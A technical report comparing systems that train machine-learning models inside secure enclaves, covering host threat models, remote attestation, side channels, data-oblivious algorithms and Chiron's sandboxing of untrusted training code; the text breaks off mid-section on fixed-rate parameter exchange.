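# Training machine-learning models inside secure enclaves: Chiron, OblivML, Myelin and later systems compared by what they assume about the host

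## What an enclave hides from the host, and what it does not

A secure enclave is a region of a computer that the processor shields from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. The technology is generally called a trusted execution environment. Since 2016 researchers have trained machine-learning models inside enclaves so that the owners of confidential data can rent a computer without trusting the provider. Much of the early work uses Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects a single program. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and some graphics chips now have protections of their own.

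Suppose five hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. No hospital has enough cases alone, and none may show its records to the others. They lack a suitable machine, so they rent one from a cloud company. Their records will sit for hours or days on hardware that none of them controls. The host is everything outside the enclave: the operator, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several tenants), the disks, the network and the memory chips.

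### The parties

The hospitals own the data. A software company may have written the training code. Someone will own the finished model, and its users may be doctors at a sixth hospital that contributed no records. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, a survey, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) expect data owners, host, model owners and receivers of results to be different and mutually distrustful in most cases. The provider of the training code belongs on that list too, because code that reads patient records can also try to leak them.

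One party often holds several of these roles, and the three best-known early systems assign them differently. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), several data owners agree on public training code and share the model, which is close to the hospital case. The paper doesn't name its system, so this report calls it OblivML. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) is designed for commercial machine-learning services, where the cloud company runs the machines and supplies the training code, which it keeps secret. The customer owns the data and is the only one who may query the model. In Myelin, the system from *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018), many data providers serve one "data consumer", who designs the model and wants exclusive use of it. The hardware may belong to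 that consumer or to someone else.

### What the machine computes

Nearly all the training in these systems is some form of gradient descent. The program starts with random parameters $\theta$ and repeats one step many thousands of times:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^{(t)}}, x)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $x$ is a training example with its correct answer, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes in the opposite direction, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$. In practice the program averages the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step.

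Each training step reads patient records and leaves information about them in the parameters $\theta$, so the parameters need as much protection as the records. Hynes and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a learning algorithm could set $\theta = x$ and still meet the definition.

One processor is slow, so larger systems train with several workers and a parameter server, the process that holds the shared copy of $\theta$. Each worker has its own portion of the data. It fetches the current parameters, computes changes from a batch and sends them back, and the server adds them to its copy. The workers do not wait for one another, so a worker may compute its changes from parameters that the others have since updated. Hunt and colleagues measured the effect of this staleness on a standard set of small images. Without any enclave protection, going from two workers to eight cut training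 from 9.7 hours to a little over three and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### How SGX protects a program

In *Intel SGX Explained*, Costan and Devadas pieced together the mechanism from Intel's manuals, papers and patents. The processor reserves a block of memory and divides it into 4-kilobyte pages. It blocks all access to them from outside an enclave, including access by the operating system, the hypervisor and devices such as network cards. On the processors they studied, a forbidden read returned all ones. The operating system still decides which enclave gets which page, but the processor checks each decision against its own table, so the operating system cannot give one page to two enclaves or map a page to an address where the program does not expect it.

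Enclave data are unencrypted in the registers and caches inside the processor package. When they leave for the memory chips, a hardware unit encrypts them and adds a check that detects tampering and the replay of old contents. The unit does not hide the addresses, so someone with a probe on the memory wires could in principle see which locations the processor was fetching, even though they could not read the records.

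Outside software can start an enclave program only with special instructions, and only at entry points that the program's author fixed in advance. If an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the register contents inside the enclave and fills the registers with dummy values before the operating system responds.

None of this lets a hospital in another city check which code an enclave holds before sending it secrets. SGX provides that check through remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement identifying the code.

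1. The host copies the training program into the enclave. The program arrives in the clear, so it cannot yet contain any secret.
2. As the pages come in, the processor computes a cryptographic hash over their contents, their addresses and their permissions. When loading ends, the hash becomes final, and the host can no longer add pages by this route. The result is the enclave's measurement. SGX measures the layout of a page and its contents by separate instructions, so whoever builds the enclave must take care that the hash covers all the code.
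3. The program inside generates its half of a key exchange. The processor binds that half to the measurement in a report, and a special enclave that Intel supplies signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel.
4. The hospital verifies the signature. It then compares the measurement with the one that it expects, having computed the hash from code that it or somebody it trusts has examined.
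5. If the two agree, the hospital completes the key exchange and sends the key to its patient records over the encrypted channel.

The cloud company can load a different program, but that program will have a different measurement, so the hospital will withhold its key. Attestation cannot establish that the approved program does only what it should. Somebody must either read the code or confine it so that it can do no harm, and the early systems differ in which approach they take.

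The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. With SGX, this includes the processor, Intel's signing enclave and its keys, and all the code in the application's enclave. It excludes the host's operating system, which is the main attraction of the design. With a confidential virtual machine, the trusted computing base does include an operating system, but it is the tenant's own.

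An enclave loses its memory when the power goes, so a long training run has to save its progress on the host's disk. The program can encrypt that progress with a key that the processor derives from a secret in its own circuitry and from the enclave's measurement. The same program on the same processor can derive the key again later, and no other program can. But the encryption doesn't prove that a saved file is the latest one. After a crash, the host could supply the parameters from the tenth pass over the data instead of the fortieth, and the file would still decrypt correctly, which is called rollback.

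Protected memory was also scarce. Hunt and colleagues report that early SGX machines had only 128 MB of it. The image set they used for timing has 50,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three bytes each, about 154 MB, so the data alone exceeds the limit. The parameters of their larger model, 6 million at four bytes each, needed only 24 MB. An enclave can use more than the available protected memory if the operating system moves pages out to ordinary memory. The processor encrypts these pages and checks on their return that they are the latest version, which it does not do for saved files. However, each move takes time and involves the operating system in running the program. Splitting the data among several enclaves, or streaming it through one in chunks, avoids some of these moves.

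### What the host still sees and controls

The operating system still manages the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. Costan and Devadas describe how a hostile operating system can use them to trace an enclave's memory accesses page by page. It marks all the enclave's pages as absent and starts the program. The first access causes a page fault, which the operating system has to handle and which reveals the page accessed. The operating system makes that page available, marks the previous one absent again and waits for the next fault. The processor conceals the last twelve bits of the address, so the host learns which 4-kilobyte page was accessed but not the position within it. Van Bulck, Weichbrodt and colleagues (2017) note that earlier researchers had already extracted sensitive data from enclaves in this way.

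The host also decides when the enclave runs. It can interrupt the program at any moment, restart it, or never run it at all. Neither Chiron nor Myelin is designed to prevent denial of service. The host can also schedule a spying program on the same processor core, where two threads share caches and execution units, and infer from small delays what the enclave is doing.

An enclave depends on the host for anything beyond pure calculation. The host supplies the time of day and the results of system calls, the requests by which a program opens a file or asks for more memory. It can return false results. For instance, it might answer a request for fresh memory with an address the program is already using, to try to make the program overwrite its own data. Security researchers call such tricks Iago attacks, and Chiron includes a layer of checks against the known ones.

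The host also controls storage and the network. Its control of storage allows rollback, in which it returns an older version of saved data. On the network, encryption hides the contents of messages between the workers and the parameter server, but the host still sees who sends to whom, how much and when. If each worker sends its changes as soon as it finishes a batch, the gaps between messages show how long each batch took.

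SGX also lets the host start the same enclave as often as it likes, and every copy has the same measurement. Two hospitals could each check a valid attestation and believe they were contributing to one joint model, while talking to two different enclaves. Hunt and colleagues warn of this confusion, which a system has to rule out with additional checks of its own.

Several of these powers let the host learn secrets without breaking any encryption. A side channel leaks information through how a program runs, such as its timing, memory addresses or power use, rather than through its output. Even arithmetic can leak information this way. Hynes and colleagues note that some processors take extra cycles to compute with numbers extremely close to zero, so timing a calculation can reveal something about the values in it. A covert channel is a side channel that the program uses on purpose. For example,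 secret training code that has read the hospitals' records could encode a few bits about a patient in the number of training steps it runs, which the host can estimate from the running time.

A program's access pattern is the sequence of memory, disk and network locations it touches. A data-oblivious program's access pattern depends only on agreed public facts, such as the size of the dataset, so the host learns nothing new from watching it.

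### What leaves the enclave

Even a flawless enclave eventually releases a model, and the model was made from the records. The usual way to limit what it can reveal is differential privacy, which requires the result to depend only slightly on any one record. A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that uses randomness is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record and every set $S$ of possible results,

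$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The formula in the Myelin paper mistakenly has the same dataset on both sides. Under the intended definition, swapping one patient's record for another's can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so an observer of the model could hardly tell which of the two records was used. With $\varepsilon = 4$ it is about 55, a much weaker guarantee. The allowance $\delta$ must be far smaller than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. Otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's whole record would satisfy the definition, since each patient would have only a $1/n$ chance of being exposed.

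The designs differ on four questions. Does the access pattern reveal enough about the records to justify the overhead of hiding it? Does the attacker have physical access to the hardware, or control only its software? How much can a host that never reads a record still alter training by replaying old files, reporting a false time or splitting the workers among copies? How much can someone learn about the patients from the finished model?

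## OblivML: every party checks the code, and the host watches memory accesses

In OblivML, the system of Ohrimenko and colleagues, each of the five hospitals would inspect the shared training code, or run an automatic verifier on it, before releasing its key. Because every hospital can then trust the code, the design can focus on the narrower problem of an honest program on a hostile machine revealing its data through the order of its memory accesses.

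OblivML is easy to confuse with ObliVM, which works differently. *ObliVM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) presents a programming language whose compiler turns programs into logic circuits. Two parties evaluate the circuits together using a cryptographic protocol called a garbled circuit, without seeing each other's inputs. This needs no trusted processor, but it assumes that both parties follow the protocol, and it is slow. Liu and colleagues measured about 580,000 AND gates per second on a pair of processor cores. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 32 such gates, so the pair can do about 18,000 additions a second, while one core can do billions without encryption. Enclaves are attractive because they avoid most of this overhead. Ohrimenko and colleagues report overheads several orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier cryptographic methods.

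### Who the attacker is

For any one hospital, the attackers are the other four hospitals and the cloud company, possibly acting together. The cloud company controls all the software outside the enclave and all the hardware except the processor chip. It therefore has all the host's powers over storage, network and page tables. It can also attach a probe to the memory wires and read or change whatever leaves the chip, but it cannot open the processor that runs the training.

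Ohrimenko and colleagues exclude denial of service and attacks that measure power consumption or running time. They assume the code is benign, meaning it never leaks secrets on purpose. They also do not limit what the correct output reveals. If the model has memorised a patient's record, the other hospitals can extract it from the parameters they receive as output.

The exclusion of timing matters less because a program that always executes the same instructions on the same addresses avoids the main causes of data-dependent running time. Some variation remains, such as that caused by slow arithmetic on numbers very close to zero, which Myelin later masked.

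### What "data-oblivious" means exactly

Let $D$ be the hospitals' data and $P$ the list of facts that everyone agrees to treat as public. Let $\tau(P, D)$ be the trace of a training run: the full sequence of accesses to memory, disk and network that the attacker can observe. The program is data-oblivious if there is an efficient algorithm $\mathcal{S}$, called a simulator, that receives only $P$ and produces a fake trace that nobody can tell from the real one:

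$$\mathcal{S}(P) \approx \tau(P, D) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ consistent with } P.$$

The sign $\approx$ means that no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish the two sides with more than a negligible advantage. The cloud company could run the simulator itself, without any patient data, so if the simulator's output looks just like the real trace, the company learns nothing from the real trace beyond $P$.

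For many oblivious programs, the simulator simply runs the training program on a made-up dataset of the right size, such as all zeros. If the addresses never depend on the contents of the records, this run accesses the same addresses as the real one, and encryption hides the difference in contents.

Everything in $P$ leaks by definition, so a hospital has to check $P$ carefully. For a program that sorts patients into groups, $P$ would contain the number of patients, measurements per patient, groups and rounds. The hospitals have to fix the number of rounds in advance, because if the program stopped as soon as the groups settled, the host would learn how quickly they settled, which depends on the patients' data.

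*TENNOR*, a later system by Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), uses a definition of the same kind for training neural networks inside a confidential virtual machine, but it counts the number and positions of the non-zero input values as public, so they are part of $P$. In a hospital table with one column per diagnosis, and a one wherever a patient has it, those positions reveal the diagnoses. Qu and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to compute on every column whether or not it holds a zero. They found that this adds at most 0.07% to the running time, but their main measurements leave it out.

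Data-obliviousness resembles differential privacy, and *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (2018) suggests comparing the two. Differential privacy limits how much the results can differ between two datasets that differ in one record. Data-obliviousness is far stricter because the memory-access traces must be practically indistinguishable for any two datasets with the same public facts, even if every record differs. However, it covers only what the host sees during training and doesn't limit what the trained model reveals about the data.

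### The oblivious building blocks

A function that returns the larger of two secret numbers usually contains a branch:

```
if (x > y)  result = x;
else        result = y;
```

The two assignments sit at different addresses in the program. A host that can see which instructions the processor fetches therefore learns whether $x > y$, and from enough such comparisons it can work out, for instance, the order of the patients by age. OblivML avoids the branch:

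```
flag   = greater(x, y);
result = move_if(flag, x, y);
```

The first line compares the numbers in the processor's registers and stores a one or a zero. The second uses a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value from one register to another only if a condition holds. The processor loads both numbers and executes the same instructions in the same order whichever is larger. Only the registers show whether the copy took place, and the host cannot read them.

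A compiler may turn the second version back into a branch if its optimiser estimates that the branch would run faster. Programmers therefore write these small pieces in assembly language, which the compiler does not rewrite. Qu and colleagues do this and also switch off compiler optimisation, but they do not claim that their whole compiled program is oblivious.

The program must also read array elements without revealing their positions. The simple solution is to read every element and keep the right one with a conditional move, which takes 1,000 reads for an array of 1,000 numbers. Ohrimenko and colleagues use fewer reads. The processor moves memory in 64-byte lines, and the attacker in their model sees which line the program uses but not the position within it. A line holds 16 four-byte numbers, so the array occupies 63 lines. The program can therefore make 63 reads, one per line, each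 at the offset the wanted number has in its own line, and keep only the right number. This is safe only if no attacker can tell which part of a line the program reads.

Oblivious RAM is a general-purpose alternative. It makes extra reads and writes for every access and keeps moving the data around, so that an observer learns only how many accesses the program made. A programmer could run an ordinary training program on top of it with few other changes. But it adds this work to all of the program's accesses, many of which already happen in a fixed order. OblivML instead uses algorithms designed for specific tasks, which add work only where the access pattern would otherwise depend on the data.

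#### Sorting

Many of these designs depend on sorting. Familiar methods such as quicksort decide what to compare next from the results so far, which reveals the order of the data. A sorting network instead fixes all its comparisons in advance. For four numbers, the following five steps are enough: compare positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3, and each time put the smaller number first. The list 9, 4, 7, 2 becomes

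4, 9, 7, 2 → 4, 9, 2, 7 → 2, 9, 4, 7 → 2, 7, 4, 9 → 2, 4, 7, 9.

Any other four numbers would go through the same five comparisons. If each compare-and-swap uses conditional moves, the host can't tell whether a swap happened.

The usual construction, bitonic sort, needs on the order of $n \log^2 n$ steps for $n$ items. For 131,072 items, it makes 153 passes over the whole list and performs about 10 million compare-and-swaps, while an ordinary merge sort needs some 2.2 million comparisons.

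A program can sort by a secret key to bring related records together without revealing which ones they are. It can also mix real entries with dummies, sort the dummies to the end and cut the list off at an agreed length.

#### Shuffling

Gradient descent works better when each batch is a random mixture of records, so OblivML shuffles the records first and then reads them in order. The enclave usually cannot hold the whole dataset, so it has to shuffle encrypted records in the host's memory without revealing where each one ends up. *Prochlo* (2017) describes the basic step. The enclave reads a small portion of the records, permutes them in private memory, encrypts them under a different key so that the host cannot match them to the originals, and writes them back. Each step mixes only one portion, so the enclave has to repeat it, on portions chosen by a public rule, until the host can no longer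 infer anything about the overall permutation.

A shuffle can need far fewer memory accesses than a sort. *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis* (Sasy and Ohrimenko, 2020) uses the Melbourne shuffle as a component. To shuffle $n$ records, it makes a number of accesses proportional to $cn$ if the enclave has private memory for about $\sqrt[c]{n}$ records. With a million records and $c = 2$, it needs private memory for about a thousand, and the number of times it accesses each record does not grow with the dataset. A bitonic sort of the same list would take 210 passes.

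Sasy and Ohrimenko then ask whether shuffling is the right way to form batches at all, given that the hospitals may want differential privacy for the model. When a computation with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ runs on a random sample of $m$ records out of $n$, and nobody can see which records are in the sample, the effective parameter for the whole dataset falls to

$$\varepsilon' = \log\!\left(1 + \tfrac{m}{n}\,(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right).$$

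For $\varepsilon = 1$ and samples of 1% of the data, $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.017. The gain disappears if the host can see which records the enclave fetched, so revealing even a list of randomly chosen record numbers can weaken the privacy guarantee on the finished model.

Shuffling helps privacy because each record appears in only one batch per pass over the data, but Sasy and Ohrimenko calculate that hidden sampling protects privacy better. Over one pass, its $\varepsilon$ is on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$ times that of shuffling, or about a tenth for 1% samples, ignoring logarithmic terms. Their algorithm prepares all the samples for a pass with two oblivious shuffles and one scan. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets, models trained with sampling were as accurate as those trained with shuffling.

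### Five algorithms

**K-means** divides records into $k$ groups, each with a centre. In every round, the program adds each record to a running total for the group whose centre is nearest. At the end of the round, it moves each centre to the average of its group's records. An ordinary program writes only to the chosen group's total, so the host learns which patients belong together. OblivML writes to all $k$ totals for every record. The chosen group's total receives the record's values, and the others receive a dummy update that leaves them unchanged. The program already has to compute each record's distance to all $k$ centres, so writing to all $k$ totals adds a similar amount of work.

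**A support vector machine** looks for a weight vector $w$ that separates two classes. For an example $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$, the loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\langle w, x\rangle),$$

along with a term that keeps $w$ small. If an example lies well on the correct side, its loss is zero and it contributes nothing to the gradient, so an ordinary program skips the rest of the calculation. The host then learns which patients are clear cases and which are borderline or misclassified. OblivML carries out the calculation for every example and uses a conditional move to discard the contribution where it should be zero.

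**Neural networks** need few changes. Most of the work is multiplying matrices, and a standard matrix multiplication reads the same addresses whatever the numbers are. Ohrimenko and colleagues identify two exceptions, the label vector and certain activation functions. To record that a patient belongs to class 7, the program usually writes a one in the seventh place of a vector of zeros, and the address of that write reveals the class. The oblivious version writes to every place. Activation functions are the nonlinear functions applied between layers, and some implementations branch depending on the input. An implementation of the hyperbolic tangent, for example, may branch to different formulas for small and large inputs. An oblivious implementation computes every formula and selects the right result with conditional moves.

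**Matrix factorization** is the hardest of the five. Its standard use is recommending films. Each user $i$ has a profile vector $u_i$, each film $j$ has a vector $v_j$, and the program adjusts them until $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle$ comes close to the rating $r_{ij}$ wherever a rating exists. Leaving aside a term that keeps the vectors small, one step for a user is

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \gamma \sum_{j} \left(r_{ij} - \langle u_i, v_j\rangle\right) v_j,$$

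where the sum runs over the films that user $i$ has rated and $\gamma$ is the step size. The program fetches exactly those films' vectors, so the access pattern shows who rated what, and that may be as sensitive as the ratings. With patients and drugs in place of users and films, it would show who takes which drug. Treating every empty cell of the table as a dummy rating would hide this, but the work would then grow with the number of users times the number of films.

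OblivML makes one copy of a user's profile for each rating, so that the amount of work depends on the number of ratings. The copying must not reveal how many ratings a user has. Ohrimenko and colleagues consider three users with four, one and one ratings, written (a,4), (b,1), (c,1). A naive program would read profile a and write four copies, then read b and write one, then read c and write one. The host cannot read the profiles, but it could work out how many ratings each user has by counting the writes after each read.

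The remedy is to interleave the copies so that the rhythm stays constant. Six copies for three users make an average of two, so the program can write two copies after each profile it reads:

| Profile read | Copies written | Copies still to write |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, a | a, a |
| b | b, a | a |
| c | c, a | none |

The list a, a, b, a, c, a contains the right number of each profile. The host sees one read and two writes, repeated three times, which it could have predicted from the totals of three users and six ratings. If b had come first, the program would have had only one real copy to write where the pattern requires two, so an oblivious sort first has to put the users in an order that avoids this. More sorting places the copies next to the right ratings, so that the program can do the arithmetic in list order.

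**Decision trees** are the only models that OblivML evaluates but does not train. Each node in a tree tests a value, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees, and the result determines which node to visit on the next level. An ordinary program reads only one node per level, so a host watching its memory accesses can work out the results. OblivML stores each level as an array, fetches the current node with an oblivious array read and compares the values without a branch.

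Law, Leung and colleagues (2020) later made tree training oblivious in *Secure Collaborative Training and Inference for XGBoost*. They adapted XGBoost, a popular program that builds many small trees in sequence, using oblivious primitives based partly on those of OblivML. They note that the ordinary training algorithm's memory accesses reveal which feature it chose at each node and even the complete ordering of the data samples. Their version first sets the possible dividing points for each feature by sorting and merging summaries of the data. It then adds each level of the tree in a single scan of the records. For each record, it obliviously fetches the statistics of the record's node, updates them and writes them back. An ordinary tree grows only where growth helps, so its shape carries information. To hide that shape, the oblivious version always builds a full tree and fills the unneeded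 places with dummy nodes.

Law and colleagues also extended the requirement for unanimous agreement to commands, so the enclave loads data or starts training, for example, only after every data owner has signed the same command. They report that Ant Financial uses the system in production to model credit risk, and that Scotiabank leads an effort with other Canadian banks to use it against money laundering. They don't say whether these users turn on the oblivious mode.

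### What obliviousness costs

Ohrimenko and colleagues timed all five algorithms on Intel Skylake processors, the first generation with SGX. They compared the fully protected version, which ran oblivious algorithms on encrypted data inside an enclave, to a version that processed unencrypted data outside an enclave.

| Algorithm | Dataset | Running time relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.03 |
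| Support vector machine | SUSY (simulated particle collisions) | 1.08 |
| K-means | MNIST | 2.99 |
| Decision trees (evaluation only) | Nursery (school applications) | 31.1 |
| Matrix factorization | MovieLens (film ratings) | 115 |

In absolute terms, matrix factorization went from 0.43 seconds to 49.

The range is so wide because an oblivious program must do the work that an ordinary one skips. The neural network skips almost nothing, so it slows down very little. The support vector machine has to compute $\langle w, x\rangle$ for every example before it can skip anything, and the remaining steps take little computation. K-means slows down because it has to perform dummy updates. A decision tree is normally fast because it follows one branch and ignores the others. In a full tree ten levels deep, an ordinary evaluation touches 10 of 1,023 nodes, whereas an oblivious one has to scan every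 level, though reading only one entry per memory line reduces the overhead.

Matrix factorization slows down the most because it normally saves work by skipping empty cells in the ratings table, and hiding which cells are full takes repeated sorting. The MovieLens set has 100,000 ratings. A bitonic sorting network of the next suitable size makes 153 passes over its list, while the unprotected program does a short calculation for each rating. This rough estimate suggests that a slowdown of around a hundred times comes from the method itself rather than from careless programming.

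Law and colleagues trained decision trees with XGBoost on a synthetic set of 100,000 records with 126 features. Enclaves and encryption alone slowed training by a factor of 4.5 to 5.1. Making the algorithm oblivious slowed it by a further factor of 16.7 to 178.2, depending on settings such as tree depth and the number of dividing points. Law and colleagues suggest that using more trees with fewer dividing points might give the same accuracy in less time.

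The low overhead for neural networks holds only for dense ones, in which every neuron takes part in every calculation. Some networks have an output layer with hundreds of thousands of neurons, one for each possible label, and computing all of them for each example takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut uses hashing to find the few neurons likely to respond strongly to an example and ignores the others. Which neurons it selects depends on the example, so the host can again learn something about the example from the memory accesses.

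Qu and colleagues built TENNOR to keep this shortcut while hiding it. For each batch, TENNOR goes through the table of neurons in a fixed order and uses oblivious sorting and hash tables to match neurons with the examples that need them. With 44 threads, it was between 37 and 470 times as fast as a version on oblivious RAM, which could use only one thread. With eight threads, it was 13.7 to 157 times as fast. At the largest size, with 325,000 labels, a batch took the oblivious-RAM version 208 hours and TENNOR about 26 minutes. But a batch is only 32 examples, and Qu and colleagues extrapolate that a full pass over that dataset would take TENNOR 24,364 hours, or nearly three years. A pass over their smallest dataset, with about 31,000 labels, would take 30.5 hours. In TENNOR, too, sorting takes most of the time.

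TENNOR's speed-ups cannot be compared with OblivML's ratios, because OblivML's baseline has no protection, while TENNOR's is already slowed by oblivious RAM. Together, the results still suggest that the overhead of hiding memory accesses depends mainly on the algorithm's structure. That overhead remains substantial for sparse computation, even after ten years of better oblivious techniques.

### Testing the traces, and the limits of the design

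A proof that an algorithm is oblivious doesn't rule out leaks caused by errors in the program that implements it. Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore recorded the memory traces of their implementations on different inputs of the same size and compared them. The first comparisons exposed such errors. Any hospital that wants to check the code for itself can run the same kind of test. The test can find a leak but can't rule one out, because it covers only the inputs tested.

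For each new algorithm, someone must also find every place where the memory accesses depend on the data, design a replacement and prove that it works. Ohrimenko and colleagues did not provide an oblivious version of max pooling, a common component of image-recognition networks. Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, and a straightforward implementation branches on which value is the largest. Myelin later included an oblivious version.

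A more basic restriction is that every party must be able to inspect all the code. For TENNOR that would mean reading about 5,000 lines of C++, which a specialist could do but a hospital perhaps could not, so the hospitals may have to rely on an auditor they all trust. The auditor must also confirm that the source code compiles to exactly the program whose measurement appears in the attestation. A company that makes its money from its training code and will not show it to anyone cannot take part.

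## Chiron: the training code is secret and may be hostile

Chiron lets such a company take part. When Hunt and colleagues designed it, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were already selling machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded its data, the service trained a model, and the customer paid to query it. Google's service hid everything about the method. Amazon's let customers set a few options, such as the size of the model, and Microsoft's let them pick a type of model without showing how it worked. Customers had to hand over their data to providers that could keep their own methods secret.

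Chiron is meant to keep both the customer's records and the provider's training code secret. Suppose the customer is a single hospital with enough records to train a model. The provider owns the machines, so it has all the host's powers. Hunt and colleagues assume that real providers have little interest in stealing data and would give up access to it to win over customers who now stay away. That explains why a provider might adopt Chiron, but the design aims to protect the records even from a provider that wants them. Chiron can't stop the provider from delivering a poor model or refusing to train one, so the hospital has to hold back some records and test the model on them.

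### Why an enclave alone fails

An enclave protects the program inside it from the host machine, but it does not protect data from that program. Enclave code needs some way to return results, so SGX lets it write to ordinary memory outside the enclave. A hostile training program could decrypt the hospital's records and copy them there, where the operating system could read them. Attestation would not expose this, because the hospital has never seen the code and has no hash that it knows to be safe.

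Even if such copies are blocked, a program can still leak data through its requests to the operating system. When it reads a file, it can choose the number and size of the reads to encode a patient's diagnosis. A program not designed to leak data would do so this way only by accident, but here the same company may control both the program and the operating system, so it can choose a code in advance.

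Chiron reuses Ryoan, a sandbox that Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) built to prevent this kind of collusion. A sandbox runs an untrusted program and restricts what it can do. Ryoan sits inside the enclave, around the provider's code. It stops the code from passing data to the host, while the enclave stops the host from tampering with the sandbox.

Ryoan builds on Native Client, Google's sandbox for compiled programs. Before a program starts, Native Client decodes its machine code into instructions and rejects the program unless every memory access stays within an assigned region and every jump leads to a permitted place. Ryoan also rejects programs that contain SGX instructions or that generate new code while running, since the check would miss that code. Once the program has received secret data, it can no longer send requests to the operating system. The sandbox handles the program's requests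 itself, using files that exist only in enclave memory and a fixed-size memory pool.

Ryoan is designed for short requests, such as scanning an email for viruses. It pads or cuts each answer to a length that depends only on the length of the input, then resets the program's memory so nothing carries over to the next request. The overhead is highest when each request involves little work. A program that predicted disease risks took 419% longer than without protection, while image recognition took 27% longer. Training runs for hours on the same data and needs many messages, so Chiron uses fixed-rate messages instead of Ryoan's single answer per request.

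### Who has to trust what

The hospital does not have to trust the provider's code, but it does have to trust Intel's processor and attestation service, the Ryoan sandbox, the Theano machine-learning library and a C compiler. The provider has to trust the sandbox too, and Hunt and colleagues expect a disinterested third party to distribute it. All of this software is public, so anyone can inspect it. The processor attests to the sandbox, and the sandbox attests to the machine-learning tools.

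With Theano, the programmer describes a model but doesn't write the code that trains it. For a simple model that predicts yes or no, the programmer defines the prediction as $y = \sigma(W^\top x)$, where $W$ holds the parameters and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The programmer also specifies the loss and the rule for updating $W$. Theano then works out the gradient, writes C code for the calculations and compiles it. The provider's secrets are in the description, and everyone uses the same tools to carry it out.

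Theano runs inside the enclave but outside the sandbox, because it generates new machine code and the sandbox forbids that. Hunt and colleagues considered putting it in the sandbox and checking the generated code before running it. The hospital would then have had less code to trust, but Native Client's developers had reported slowdowns of up to 43% for sandboxed programs. They chose speed, and they assume that public, well-understood tools are not designed to steal data. They also need to assume that Theano and the compiler have no bugs the provider could exploit. The provider writes the descriptions that both tools process, and a carefully crafted one might let the provider's code escape the sandbox.

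Even an honest compiler could have revealed something about the model to the host, because the usual one, gcc, writes files as it works. Hunt and colleagues could not stop gcc from writing these files, so they switched to a compiler that works entirely in memory.

### From setup to finished model

A large job uses several training enclaves and a separate enclave for the parameter server. Because the host could mix in duplicate enclaves, Chiron checks that they all belong to the same job before any data arrive:

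1. The parameter server and the training enclaves verify each other by attestation and set up encrypted channels.
2. The parameter server generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to each training enclave. The nonce identifies that particular copy of the server.
3. The hospital verifies each training enclave, sets up a channel to it and receives the nonce. If the nonces differ, the enclaves are not all using the same server, and the hospital sends no data.
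4. Each training enclave forwards the hospital's public key to the server. If the keys differ, the enclaves are not all serving the same customer, and the server does not let training begin.

Without the last check, the provider might be able to pose as one enclave's customer and receive a copy of the joint model encrypted with the provider's own key.

Each training enclave passes through four stages: initialize, design, train and dead. In the initialize stage, the provider's code can use the network and the disk, for example to fetch the company's latest settings. The enclave holds no patient records yet, so the code has none to leak. When the code is ready, it calls `get_data`.

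That call starts the design stage. The sandbox cuts off the network and disk and gives the provider's code the task, such as predicting sepsis, and access to the records. The code can analyze the records and choose a model to suit them, such as a support vector machine or a neural network. It then passes a description of the model to `build_model`, and Theano turns the description into a training function.

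When Chiron uses several enclaves, the provider's code in each one receives only part of the data, but all the enclaves have to train the same model. Chiron therefore lets the code in each enclave broadcast one fixed-size message to the others. The provider can make one enclave the leader, which chooses a model based on its own portion of the records and broadcasts the choice.

In the train stage, the provider's code divides the records into batches and calls `train_model` on each batch, which runs the function that Theano generated. The code may transform the data first, for example by rotating or scaling images. Two other calls, `examine_model` and `test_model`, let the code inspect the loss or the gradients and measure accuracy on a validation set. When the code determines that the model is good enough, it calls `finish`.

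After this, the provider's code never runs in the enclave again. The trusted code encrypts the model with a key supplied by the hospital, sends the hospital a hash of the model and stores the encrypted file on the host. The provider has the file but can't decrypt it. The hospital has the key, so the provider must withhold the file if it wants to hide the model from the hospital.

To use the model, the hospital sends encrypted queries to a query enclave, which the provider runs. Each query includes the hash of the model that the hospital expects, and the enclave answers only if the hash matches the model it has loaded, so the host can't substitute an older version. If the provider's code for preparing the inputs is secret, it runs in a sandbox inside the query enclave. The code sees the queries and the answers but cannot send them elsewhere, and Chiron gives every answer the same length. Hostile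 training code could build a model that memorizes records and reveals them to anyone who knows what to ask, so Chiron lets only the hospital query the model.

### Exchanging parameters at a fixed rate

The host can see when an enclave exchanges parameters with the server. If exchanges happened after every batch, the provider's code could use their timing to signal to the host, for example by pausing before an exchange to send a one and not pausing to send a zero.

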